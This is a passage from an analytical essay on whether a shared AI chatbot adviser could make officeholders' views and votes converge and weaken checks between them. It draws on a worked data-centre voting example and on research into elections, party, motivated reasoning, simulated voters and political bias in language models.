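A chatbot that influences officeholders only through its advice competes with everything else that shapes their decisions, such as the next election, hopes of a better job, party loyalty and convictions that may be decades old. An adviser can weaken some of these pressures more easily than others. Weakening them wouldn't always make officeholders more alike, because some of these pressures make their preferences more similar.

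### Voters and re-election

So far, A, B and C have voted on the data centre according to their own weights. Someone who wants to be re-elected also considers what the voters care about. Suppose a share r of an officeholder's decision follows the voters and the rest follows the officeholder's own view:

weight behind the vote = r × (voters' weight, as the officeholder sees it) + (1 − r) × (officeholder's own weight)

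Suppose also that B and C start with the same weights as their voters, and that the chatbot's jobs-leaning answer changes only B's and C's own weights. The table shows how far each would have to move towards the jobs frame (the fraction λ from the earlier sections) before supporting the bill.

| Share r of the decision that follows the voters | B supports the bill at λ = | C supports the bill at λ = |
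|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.75 | never | 0.74 |

If voters' wishes carry three quarters of the weight in B's vote, B votes against the bill to keep the seat, even after fully adopting the frame and coming to want the data centre. Elections can therefore preserve a check after officeholders' preferences have converged. People who hold the information-only view often say that voters keep officeholders' aims apart, but in this example only the officeholders' votes differ.

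It is hard to say how large r is. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) cites research that compared US House votes from 2008 to 2016 with public opinion on the same issues in a large national survey. Democratic members voted with the majority of their constituents 69% of the time, and Republican members 52% of the time, barely more often than chance. Other research it cites found that Republican candidates often took more extreme positions than would have best helped them win.

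These percentages don't give us r, because a member can agree with the district without fearing it. B's suburb probably elected B partly because B already worried about household bills. Members can also disagree with their districts because they misjudge what voters want. There is better evidence that voters' opinions influence some votes. In 2008, researchers surveyed New Mexicans about a proposed tax rebate and gave the results to some state legislators before the vote. Those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than legislators who hadn't seen the results.

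The pull of voters also depends on whether they have an opinion. Voters in B's suburb will notice a rise in their electricity bills, but few voters anywhere have a view on how a state should store its records. On legislation like that, r is close to zero, and an adviser's influence on the officeholder carries over fully to the vote.

### Judges and officials who cannot run again

Federal judges in the United States hold office for life, so r is zero for them in every case. The judges who took Henry Manne's economics course had no voters pulling them back to their old positions. An elected official might have changed less after the same course.

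Many American states elect their trial judges, which makes a comparison possible. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 criminal cases in Pennsylvania and found that judges passed longer sentences as their next election approached. They argue that voters notice a lenient sentence more readily than a harsh one. Elections therefore pushed these judges in the same direction. If voters everywhere want roughly the same thing, seeking re-election makes officeholders more alike, whether or not they share an AI adviser.

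Term limits remove the reelection incentive for some officials. An American president in a second term can't run again, and neither can a governor who has reached a state's term limit. In Sheffer and Loewen's experiment, a reminder of the next election affected only politicians who planned to run in it. Officials in their last term may still care about their party, their reputation or a different office, but their voters have lost their main means of influencing them. A second-term president could therefore be more open to an adviser's influence than the members of Congress who are supposed to resist the president.

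### Ambition

Officeholders who want a higher office pay attention to the people who could give it to them. If B hopes to become governor, B has to think about the whole state as well as the suburb, and may start to care more about jobs in A's district. If A, B and C all want to be governor, they face the same future electorate and have a reason to move towards its views. But they also have to beat one another, so each needs a way to stand out from the other two.

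A shared adviser could weaken the second effect. All three might ask the same chatbot which position on the data centre would win a statewide election and get the same answer. The chatbot wouldn't have to change what any of them cares about, only tell them how to get it. But each would still want to be governor, and only one of them can be. That rivalry gives each a reason to look for mistakes in the others' positions, and the chatbot can't easily remove that reason.

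### Party

Party divides officeholders on most contested bills, but it can also unite those who are meant to check one another. A president and a legislative majority from the same party share donors, voters and a label, and each does better if the other looks successful. A party leader can also deny members campaign money or a good committee seat.

Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments on local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. All three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, people who saw their opponents as especially threatening, and politicians in very competitive districts. Competitive elections, which are supposed to keep politicians close to their voters, were thus also associated with a stronger desire to keep the other party out, perhaps because politicians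 in safe seats have less to fear.

A chatbot is unlikely to weaken that motive much. Even members of the public, who have no political career to protect, changed their views less when an AI model argued against their own party. An officeholder who changed sides would also lose allies, and a better forecast of electricity prices wouldn't make up for that.

Party affects beliefs about facts as well. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021), in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, gave matching surveys to American government officials and members of the public. The officials' factual beliefs were consistently more accurate than the public's, but the gap between the parties was no smaller. If part of the disagreement between officeholders comes from this gap, an adviser whom both parties believed could reduce that disagreement without changing how anyone weighs competing goals. Whether they would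 believe it depends on how officeholders treat evidence they don't like.

### Prior convictions

Politicians can read the same figures and reach different conclusions. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues showed this in experiments on 954 Danish politicians, according to The Living Library's *The role of evidence in politics*. Participants saw performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and said which had done better. Only one answer was correct, but when the researchers labelled one supplier public and the other private, politicians' opinions about privatisation influenced their reading of the figures.

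The researchers had expected more evidence to help, reasoning that people can't ignore it for ever. They gave some politicians more information without changing which supplier was better. Those politicians instead relied more on their prior attitudes. Two of the researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, titled their account of the result *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports largely the same results for ordinary voters.

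This is motivated reasoning, in which people interpret information so that it supports a conclusion they already favour. It is a problem for the information-only view's claim that a shared adviser gives officeholders the same facts. A and C may get identical answers about the data centre and still expect it to create different numbers of jobs.

Motivated reasoning also makes officeholders harder to sway by framing, since C can skim the paragraphs on jobs and read the one on farmland twice. It therefore keeps officeholders different in both their beliefs and their positions, although nobody would want to encourage it.

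Christensen and Moynihan (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the policy information. They also resisted attempts to correct their biases more than the public did. Justifying positions is part of a politician's job, so a request for reasons may prompt them to defend their views when they should be checking them. Requiring officeholders to explain in writing why they followed or rejected a chatbot's advice might therefore keep their positions further apart and make them less accurate.

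Officials may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people trusted an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. But in the third, 1,345 civil servants showed no such selectivity. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants had become more alert to the problem after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. If so, officials' habits with AI can change quickly after a public failure.

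Officeholders don't always resist evidence. The American policy makers in Lee's earlier study moved towards expert findings even when the findings didn't suit their party, and Brazilian mayors acted on research about tax reminder letters. Danish politicians have argued about privatisation for decades, while few mayors had strong feelings about the letters. The data centre is somewhere in between. A politician who has campaigned for years against building on farmland will probably resist a chatbot's figures, but a new member who has never thought about data centres has no position to defend.

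Dahlmann and Petersen expect evidence to change attitudes eventually, as it has on global warming, because few Danish politicians could stay credible while denying clear evidence for years. A chatbot can give an officeholder far more evidence than most researchers do. The Danish experiments tested politicians over only a few minutes, so they don't show whether a year of consistent answers from a chatbot would weaken the same convictions.

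### The voters that officeholders see

The formula at the start of this section contains the voters' weights as the officeholder sees them. An officeholder who wants to follow the voters has to know what they want, and many politicians are wrong about that.

In 2012 and 2014, Broockman and Skovron asked incumbents and candidates for American state legislatures what percentage of people in their district would agree with a policy. They collected 11,803 estimates from 3,765 surveys of these politicians and compared them with survey data on local opinion. On average, politicians from both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

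| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Support that politicians estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abolishing all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% |

For background checks on gun buyers, the error was about 36 percentage points. Republican politicians made larger errors than Democrats. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician thought nearly three in four people opposed it. When both candidates in a district answered, the Republican still perceived the district as more conservative than the Democrat did, so at least one of them was wrong.

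In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they too systematically misjudged what their constituents thought. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information misjudged constituents' views more. This suggests that where an office gets its policy information also affects its idea of what voters want, so a shared adviser might affect it too.

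Politicians outside the United States are no better at judging public opinion. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues asked 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for more than 10,000 estimates of public support for policies. The politicians were hardly more accurate than ordinary citizens, and they misjudged even their own party's voters.

Researchers disagree about why officeholders misjudge public opinion. Broockman and Skovron point to differences in who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to report having contacted their House member's office. Later research in other countries did not support that explanation. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, used two decades of surveys of Swedish members of parliament and found two other sources of error. Members were about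 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority view correctly when white-collar voters disagreed with the typical voter in their party. They also overestimated support for policies they personally favoured, which psychologists call social projection. Unelected officials do the same, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*.

Projection gives an adviser a second way to influence a vote. If a chatbot persuades B that the data centre is a good idea, B may also start to think the suburb agrees. The voters' part of the formula then shifts with B's own part, and B feels no conflict between them.

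These studies may overstate the errors, though. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left-right scale and to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. Drawing the spread halved the politicians' overestimate of how conservative their constituents were, so they may know their districts better than they can express in a single number. Even so, most began the drawing with constituents whose views were close to their own, and right-leaning politicians still overestimated their constituents' conservatism.

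### Shifted and flattened pictures of the voters

A mistaken picture of the voters doesn't necessarily make officeholders more alike. In Broockman and Skovron's data, politicians in more liberal districts did think that their districts were more liberal. The estimates rose steadily with actual support but were too conservative almost everywhere. The pattern is roughly

estimated support = shift + slope × actual support

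An error in the shift moves every district by the same amount, so the differences between districts stay the same, but a slope below 1 shrinks them.

Suppose 70% of A's voters and 40% of B's favour the data centre. If both officeholders underestimate support by ten points, their estimates are 60% and 30%, still 30 points apart. If they instead rely on a tool that shrinks each district's distance from the national average of 55% to three tenths of its true size, A sees 59.5% and B sees 50.5%. B is still loyal to the suburb, but votes for the data centre in the belief that a narrow majority there wants it.

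Neither B's weights nor the suburb's have changed in this example, so strictly it is information homogenization. B has only a false belief, which an accurate poll would correct. But the belief is about what people want, and B uses it in place of a weight when deciding how to vote. B's votes would change just as they would if B had stopped caring about bills, and they would change because of B's loyalty to voters, which should have prevented this. The argument that different voters keep officeholders' preferences apart therefore depends on how officeholders learn about those voters.

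Officeholders' misperceptions of public opinion probably do more at present to push the two parties apart than to make officeholders alike, because Republicans and Democrats make errors of different sizes. Accurate polling shared by both parties could bring them closer together by correcting these errors, and voters would have reason to welcome that convergence.

### Attempts to correct the picture

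It has been surprisingly hard to get politicians to look at a shared source of information. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website with estimates of public opinion. Only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who saw the data were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

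*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) describes the first experiment in more detail. The website covered eight issues, including immigration, abortion and the minimum wage. Some legislators could see figures for their own district, while a comparison group could see only figures for their region of the country. The researchers stressed in the invitations that the data came from a large survey funded by the National Science Foundation, and they followed up several emails with phone calls.

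The finding that the data made no difference rests on few people. If 11% of 2,346 legislators opened the website and 22% of those answered the later survey, only about 57 people remain across both groups. Each answered questions on several issues, which helps, but a modest improvement could still have gone unnoticed. The evidence that legislators had little interest in the data is stronger. Two thirds of those who answered the survey said that polling would make them more likely to follow their constituents' views than to try to change them.

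The New Mexico legislators did respond to polling, but that was one vote on a tax rebate that few people felt strongly about, and the researchers gave them the results directly. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website to see theirs, and they had long since taken sides on most of the issues it covered.

Days before two national referendums, Pereira asked 2,917 local elected officials in Switzerland to predict how their own municipality would vote, and later compared their predictions with the results. Officials he encouraged to think about the electorate more broadly were 4 to 9 percentage points more likely to predict the majority correctly. A warning against projecting their own views onto voters made officials less likely to overstate support for their own side, but it didn't help them identify the majority.

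A chatbot could give that kind of prompt every time an officeholder asked about a bill, without sending them to a separate website. If legislators won't look up what their voters think but will read it in a chatbot's answer, chatbots could do more than researchers have done to correct legislators' errors about voter opinion. They could also give many offices the same wrong figure.

### AI and constituents' letters

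Legislators learn about their voters partly from letters, emails and calls, and even a few dozen calls can change a vote. An office that receives thousands of messages has to summarise them. AI is well suited to this, and governments have begun to use it on similar material. In May 2025 the British government reported on Consult, a tool that finds the main themes in responses to public consultations. In its first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures with more than 2,000 responses, it found nearly the same themes as officials did.

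Agreement with officials suggests that the tool is accurate, but it doesn't show that the tool would preserve differences between districts. Suppose a farmer writes to C that the data centre would ruin the drainage of the fields downhill, and a resident of B's suburb writes that it would spoil a footpath. A tool that gives every office the same list of themes might put both letters under "land use". B and C would then see the same theme in their summaries, although the objections call for different changes to the bill. This is similar to giving officeholders a short menu of options, except that it limits the problems they hear about.

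Summaries of letters also can't correct for who writes them. If white-collar voters write more often, even a perfect summary will overrepresent their views. AI could still improve on current practice, because a tool can read every letter, while an overworked assistant may remember only the most recent or the angriest. It could also show the office which parts of the district never write.

Constituents may use chatbots to write the letters too. If a thousand people ask for help with a letter against the data centre, the chatbots may turn their different reasons into similar paragraphs. Staff might then take the letters for an organised campaign and give them less attention, or conclude that everyone objects for the same reason.

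### Simulated voters

A language model can also estimate a district's opinion without input from any constituents. The user tells it to answer as, for example, a 50-year-old farmer with a certain income and party, and repeats this with other descriptions until the simulated respondents match the district's demographics. This costs far less than a poll, and few state legislators can afford a poll for every bill.

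Language models may represent groups poorly for two reasons. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that most text doesn't identify its author's background, so a model told to answer as a member of a group may give an outsider's idea of that group. Models also learn to produce likely answers, which leaves out much of the variety within each group.

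The second result is about differences within groups, and it doesn't imply that groups look more alike. A model with little to go on except the word "farmer" may exaggerate how much farmers differ from everyone else, which could make C's district look more hostile to the data centre than it is. Flattening is more likely between districts with similar populations but different histories. If one suburb has had a decade of power cuts and another hasn't, a simulation based on age, income and party will give the same answer for both.

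More detailed descriptions of people help simulate them only to a limited extent. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of many real Americans in 19 studies with those of simulated versions, each built from extensive data about that person. The correlation between them averaged only about 0.2, and the simulated answers varied less than the real ones. The detail helped capture how people differed from one another but did little to improve estimates of the average. The simulations worked better for people who were more educated, richer and politically moderate.

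That last result resembles Pereira's finding about Swedish politicians, who also had a better picture of privileged voters. An office that used simulated voters to escape the bias of its mail might therefore end up with much the same bias, which would be harder to notice because the simulation would seem to cover everyone.

Conventional methods also have to fill gaps. Broockman and Skovron, and Kalla and Porter, estimated opinion in small districts by modelling how people of different ages, races and education levels answered a national survey, then weighting those groups by their numbers in each district. Such models pull estimates for places with little data towards the estimates for similar places. But the 2014 survey that Broockman and Skovron used contained real answers from 56,200 people, so an unexpected opinion among farmers had some chance of showing up. A simulation can reproduce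 only the opinions that its model learned to predict in training.

No study seems to have followed an officeholder who relied on simulated voters, so their effect on officeholders' votes can only be inferred. The danger would be greatest on new and local questions, which no pollster has asked about.

### Voters with the same adviser

So far, this section has treated voters' preferences as fixed, with officeholders perceiving them more or less accurately. But voters are starting to consult the same chatbots as officeholders. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* suggests that the 2026 midterms may be the first American elections in which meaningful numbers of them do.

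The voters in the report mostly gave the chatbot their values and asked which candidate matched them. Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude how to vote. It declined at first, but gave her voter guides and strategic advice after she asked for links to progressive groups. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate was most libertarian. Rikki Powers of Baltimore spent an hour on research that had taken him about 20 hours for the previous election.

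A chatbot used this way could strengthen the link between voters and officeholders. Voters who know which candidate shares their priorities are more likely to vote for that candidate, and voters in B's suburb would more easily notice if B stopped caring about electricity bills. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, told the newspaper that chatbots tend to mirror users' biases and describe the candidates from the voter's point of view. This mirroring makes chatbots a poor way to research candidates, but it would help preserve the differences between districts.

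However, the choice of candidates may become more uniform. Yamil Velez, a political scientist, thinks that current tools probably favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have started to publish material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. Voters in each district could find the listed candidate who best matches their values, but the lists could leave out similar kinds of candidate everywhere.

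A larger change would come if voters asked chatbots about the issues and adopted the answers. In the formula, B's vote depends on both B's weights and the voters' weights. With r at 0.5, a λ of 0.3 for B alone isn't enough to make B support the data centre. If the suburb's weights also move 30% of the way towards the same frame, and B sees the change, B supports the data centre. B's job requires this, since the voters' preferences really have changed, and a poll would show that B is representing them accurately.

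We don't know whether voters' weights are moving in this way. In the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect on American voters' average positions. People in different districts also ask different questions, and many voters never ask a chatbot about politics. But the argument that elections keep officeholders' aims apart depends on voters forming their views independently of the officeholder's adviser, and that is becoming less true.

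## Whether different preferences are enough for a check to work

To object to a bill, an officeholder needs both a motive and grounds. Officeholders have a motive if the bill's real effects are bad by their own weights, and grounds if they have beliefs or evidence that show the effects are bad. So even if voters, ambition, party and conviction keep A, B and C wanting different things, people who hold the information-only view also need to show that the three will have grounds to object before concluding that they will go on checking one another.

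A shared adviser can take away an officeholder's grounds for objecting without changing the motive to object. When everyone believes the false jobs figure, B has the same motive to object as before, because the data centre's real effects are just as bad for B. But B votes yes because the effects B expects look good.

Some checks require more justification than others. An American president can veto a bill just because he dislikes it, as long as he sends Congress some objections. A court has to justify its ruling with law and evidence, and a legislator in the minority has to persuade colleagues who don't share her priorities. Officeholders' attachment to their own office, the motive Madison relied on, doesn't supply that justification. A senator who wants to embarrass the president still has to find something wrong with what the president did.

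### Opponents look for different facts

The best defence of the information-only view is that people look for evidence about what they care about. C puts a weight of 0.6 on land, so a one-point error in the land estimate changes C's score by 0.6 and B's by only 0.2. C therefore has the most reason to check what the adviser wrote about farmland, and probably knows a drainage engineer to ask. If the adviser left farmland out, C would be the first to notice.

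The jobs figure is a harder case for this defence. A cares most about jobs and probably knows most about them, but A would support the bill at either the true or the false figure, so A gains nothing by checking. B and C would change their votes if they knew the truth, but jobs are not their subject. Under majority voting, B also can't stop the bill alone, because A and C can still pass it. B has to find the mistake and convince C, and B and C may each hope that the other will do the work. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson makes the general point in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that officials' private incentives to gather information may not match the public's interest in their doing so.

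Congress partly solves this problem by dividing the work among committees. Fong (2020), in *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, studied members who joined a committee mid-session between 1979 and 2015 because another member had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored the new committee member's bills began to vote with that member more often on the committee's subjects. Fong estimates that legislators follow expert colleagues in this way in between 5.4% and 31.5% of their voting decisions, sometimes across party lines.

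Committee members learn from hearings and from meetings with interested parties, so C could get grounds from a colleague on the labour committee without consulting a chatbot. But if that colleague took the jobs figure from the shared adviser, the mistake would spread to members who never used the adviser and think they are relying on a person.

### Opposed advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) uses an economic model to explain why two partisan investigators can uncover more than one impartial one. It assumes that whoever commissions the investigation can't see how hard anyone works and can pay only according to the resulting decision, and that investigators can hide evidence but can't forge it.

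Suppose the legislature has a compromise plan for a medium-sized data centre. It will keep the plan unless it sees strong evidence for a larger centre or for none at all. Evidence for both cancels out, and it keeps the plan. Looking for evidence on one side takes a week and succeeds with probability x.

An impartial investigator earns a bonus if the evidence changes the plan. Searching one side earns it with probability x, and searching both sides with probability

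2x(1 − x)

because evidence on both sides leaves the plan where it was. If x is 0.3, these probabilities are 30% and 42%. The second week of work adds only 12 percentage points, so the investigator won't do it unless the bonus is worth at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 weeks' pay. On average the legislature then pays 0.42 × 8.3, or 3.5 weeks' pay, for two weeks of work. If x is 0.5 or more, the second search doesn't improve the chance of a bonus at all, and no bonus is large enough.

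Now suppose the legislature hires two advocates and pays one only if the data centre grows and the other only if it is dropped. Each wins with probability x(1 − x), or 21%, and cannot win without searching. A bonus of about 4.8 weeks' pay is enough to make searching worthwhile, so the legislature pays, on average, two weeks' wages for two weeks' work. Neither advocate has to look for evidence that would cancel their own bonus. Each will hide findings that hurt their own case, but the other advocate is looking for those findings. *Partisan Advocates*, a later economics paper, lets the contract reward the information itself as well as the decision, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators.

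A chatbot doesn't get a bonus or tire of looking, so this reason for hiring two investigators doesn't apply to it. One chatbot can search for evidence on both sides for almost nothing. It can read a developer's 800-page application in a morning, which could make opposing a bill easier than ever.

But the model also assumes that the two advocates search separately. Suppose both ask the same chatbot to read the application, and the chatbot counts temporary construction jobs as permanent. The advocate against the data centre wants to find that mistake and would be paid for it, but sees only the wrong total.

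### Experts who lean opposite ways

Political scientists and economists have used similar models for legislatures that listen to experts. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1987 model, the chamber doesn't know exactly what a policy will lead to. One committee can find out, but it may slant what it reports. Their 1989 version has two informed committee members, one who wants a higher outcome than the chamber does and one who wants a lower one.

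Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who hears from two experts in turn. Both experts know the truth, and the decision-maker knows which way each leans. Hearing the second expert is always worthwhile if the two lean opposite ways and never worthwhile if they lean the same way. If experts who lean opposite ways can also rebut each other, the decision-maker may learn the whole truth.

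Intuitively, an expert who wants the data centre will exaggerate how many jobs it will create, and one who wants to save the farmland won't. If the second expert gives the same high figure, the chamber has good reason to believe it.

That inference depends on how each expert learned the figure. Suppose B starts out thinking that many jobs and few jobs are equally likely, and that any single source is right nine times out of ten. If two experts with separate sources both predict many jobs, the probability that they are right is

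0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01)

or about 99%. If both got the figure from the same chatbot, it is only 90%. B doesn't know about the chatbot, so B puts the risk of a mistake at about 1% when it is really 10%. The experts' opposed preferences add to the problem, because B would have been more suspicious of two supporters who agreed.

### Fire alarms

Grounds can also reach officeholders without any adviser. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked whether Congress neglects its duty to oversee government agencies, and distinguished two kinds of oversight. In a "police patrol", members and their staff examine a sample of an agency's work for violations. In a "fire alarm", Congress sets rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect an agency's decisions, complain about them, and challenge them in court or before Congress. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members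 sensibly prefer fire alarms, because other people do the searching and members get the credit for fixing problems.

A farmer whose field floods after the data centre goes up will know it without a chatbot, and the farmers' union will tell C. This part of the defence depends less than any other on what officeholders read.

However, fire alarms work only for harms that people can feel and trace. A household whose electricity bill rises by 4% can't tell whether the data centre is to blame, and people rarely complain about jobs that were never created. Most alarms also go off late. McCubbins and Schwartz were writing about agencies carrying out laws that Congress had passed, and by the time the field floods, the data centre has already been built. Before the vote, the union would have to forecast the harm, perhaps with the same chatbot that the legislators use. Courts are in a better position,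 because a case usually starts with someone's complaint and the judge hears from both sides.

### Whether one model can argue both sides

If B has no other source, B can at least ask the chatbot for the strongest case against the data centre. Early experiments suggested that language models do not reliably keep to an assigned side. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic characters and had models play them in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third character, told only "You are an American", was used to measure the model's default position. The partisans drifted towards that position during the debates, even when the third character was absent and even when two Republicans debated each other. When the researchers retrained a model to hold different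 views, the characters drifted towards those instead.

Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, ran ten-round debates with five other models. Republican characters consistently moved towards the Democrats' positions, while the Democrats stayed near where they started.

Both studies used small or old models, and they tested whether a character keeps its position through a long conversation, where it can reasonably change its mind, as a person might. B only needs a single document that argues one side, and a model could write a good one without holding to that side for ten rounds.

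Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, came closer to this. They found the default views of four models on 145 moral and political questions, then had the models argue for and against those views, with a fifth model judging the debates. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own default view. But when another model compared single arguments without knowing which were which, it rated those against the default view as clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence.

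The contradiction may come from the judge. In the debates, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If it shared the debaters' default views, as models often do, debaters would win more often when defending those views, however well they argued. Carro and colleagues used no human judges and acknowledge that this limits their results.

Newer models write for both sides when users ask them to. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as requests for an essay defending a Republican health policy and an essay defending a Democratic one. A model scored well if it gave both sides similar depth and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic makes Claude and used a Claude model as the grader, though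 GPT-5 agreed with the grader 92% of the time.

Two answers can have equal depth but different framing. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models for matching praise and criticism of paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. They had GPT-5.5 judge whether each pair of answers used the same rhetoric, checking for 38 techniques, including selective facts and missing context. They also ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models.

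| Model | Equal help for both sides | Consistent framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25% |

The framing scores average three grades (no bias, slight bias and frequent bias), so a score of 38% doesn't mean that 38% of the pairs were fair. The test covers American and Western controversies, and a data centre may provoke less slant than socialism does. Still, C could ask for both cases, get two essays of the same length, and not notice that only one is full of caveats. Phan and colleagues point out that each choice of words may be defensible and that the bias shows only across many answers. They also found the bias fairly easy to reduce. After training on about 1,000 prompts, a small model's framing score rose from 21% to 62%.

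People on both sides will accept a balanced answer. In a large survey, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that balanced answers lost less than 10% of each side's approval, while the models' default answers lost more, or lost more among conservatives.

How much a chatbot helps with an objection may also depend on the reason for it. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, simulated users who took the same position for different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. The models accepted the left-wing users' arguments more often, even when both users defended the same position. If C objected to the data centre on behalf of landowners' rights, the chatbot might concede less than if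 C objected on behalf of wildlife. The researchers tested openly available models, not the leading commercial ones. Retraining a model on different encyclopedias could largely erase or reverse the pattern, so a supplier's choices could affect which objections a chatbot favours.

Chatbots may also support proposals more readily than they oppose them. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 issues from the Swedish election. Grok took the supporting side in most of its answers on 50 issues and DeepSeek did so on 38, while GPT mostly stayed neutral. No model took the opposing side in most of its answers on any issue. *MillStone* (2025) found a similar lean towards "pro" positions. The wording of the issues may explain part of this lean. Even so, a check is a power to say no, and an adviser that tends towards yes is a poor source of objections.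 B can get around this by asking once whether to approve the data centre and once whether to reject it. Wording matters less in commercial models than in open ones. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), changing only the contested terms reversed the side a model took in 4.2% of comparisons for commercial models and 16.9% for open ones.

On some subjects, asking an AI adviser again doesn't help. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek kept to the Chinese government's position on every relevant issue with every prompting method the researchers tried.

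The larger difficulty is that an opposing case needs facts as well as arguments. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, six models had to infer the official reasons for 15 Romanian bills. They did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU rules into national law, but gave plausible and unfounded reasons for politically unusual ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give the right types of argument with wrong details, such as invented article numbers. Asked for the case against a data centre, a chatbot like that will probably mention farmland, water and noise, but it won't have the information that the fields downhill already flood every spring unless somebody has written it down.

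### When the defence holds

Different preferences protect a check best when at least one opponent has a source of information that doesn't depend on the shared adviser, such as the electricity company's own forecast, a witness at a hearing, or the farmer. Asking the same chatbot for a case against the bill can give C new arguments, but that case will repeat any factual mistake the chatbot made in the case for the bill.

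Someone in the office also has to notice what a summary leaves out, which takes an aide who has read the bill or grew up near the site. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is much more likely than the previous version to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions. That helps with omitted arguments, but an adviser can't mention flooding at the site if it has no information about it.

Checking also takes time. When the Kansas House voted on 113 bills in two days, a member working eight hours a day on nothing else had about eight and a half minutes per bill. That is enough time to ask a chatbot for the opposing case, but not to phone the electricity company.

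Finally, the adviser's errors have to be small enough to leave someone opposed. If the adviser had put the original bill's effect on jobs at +10 instead of +12, it would have won over C but not B. The bill would pass two to one, but B would still ask in the debate how many of the jobs are permanent, and C might listen. At +12 nobody has a reason to ask, although an error that large ought to look suspicious. But in the version where the developer pays the grid costs, C is the only opponent, and an estimate just above +6 instead of the true +3 would make the vote unanimous.
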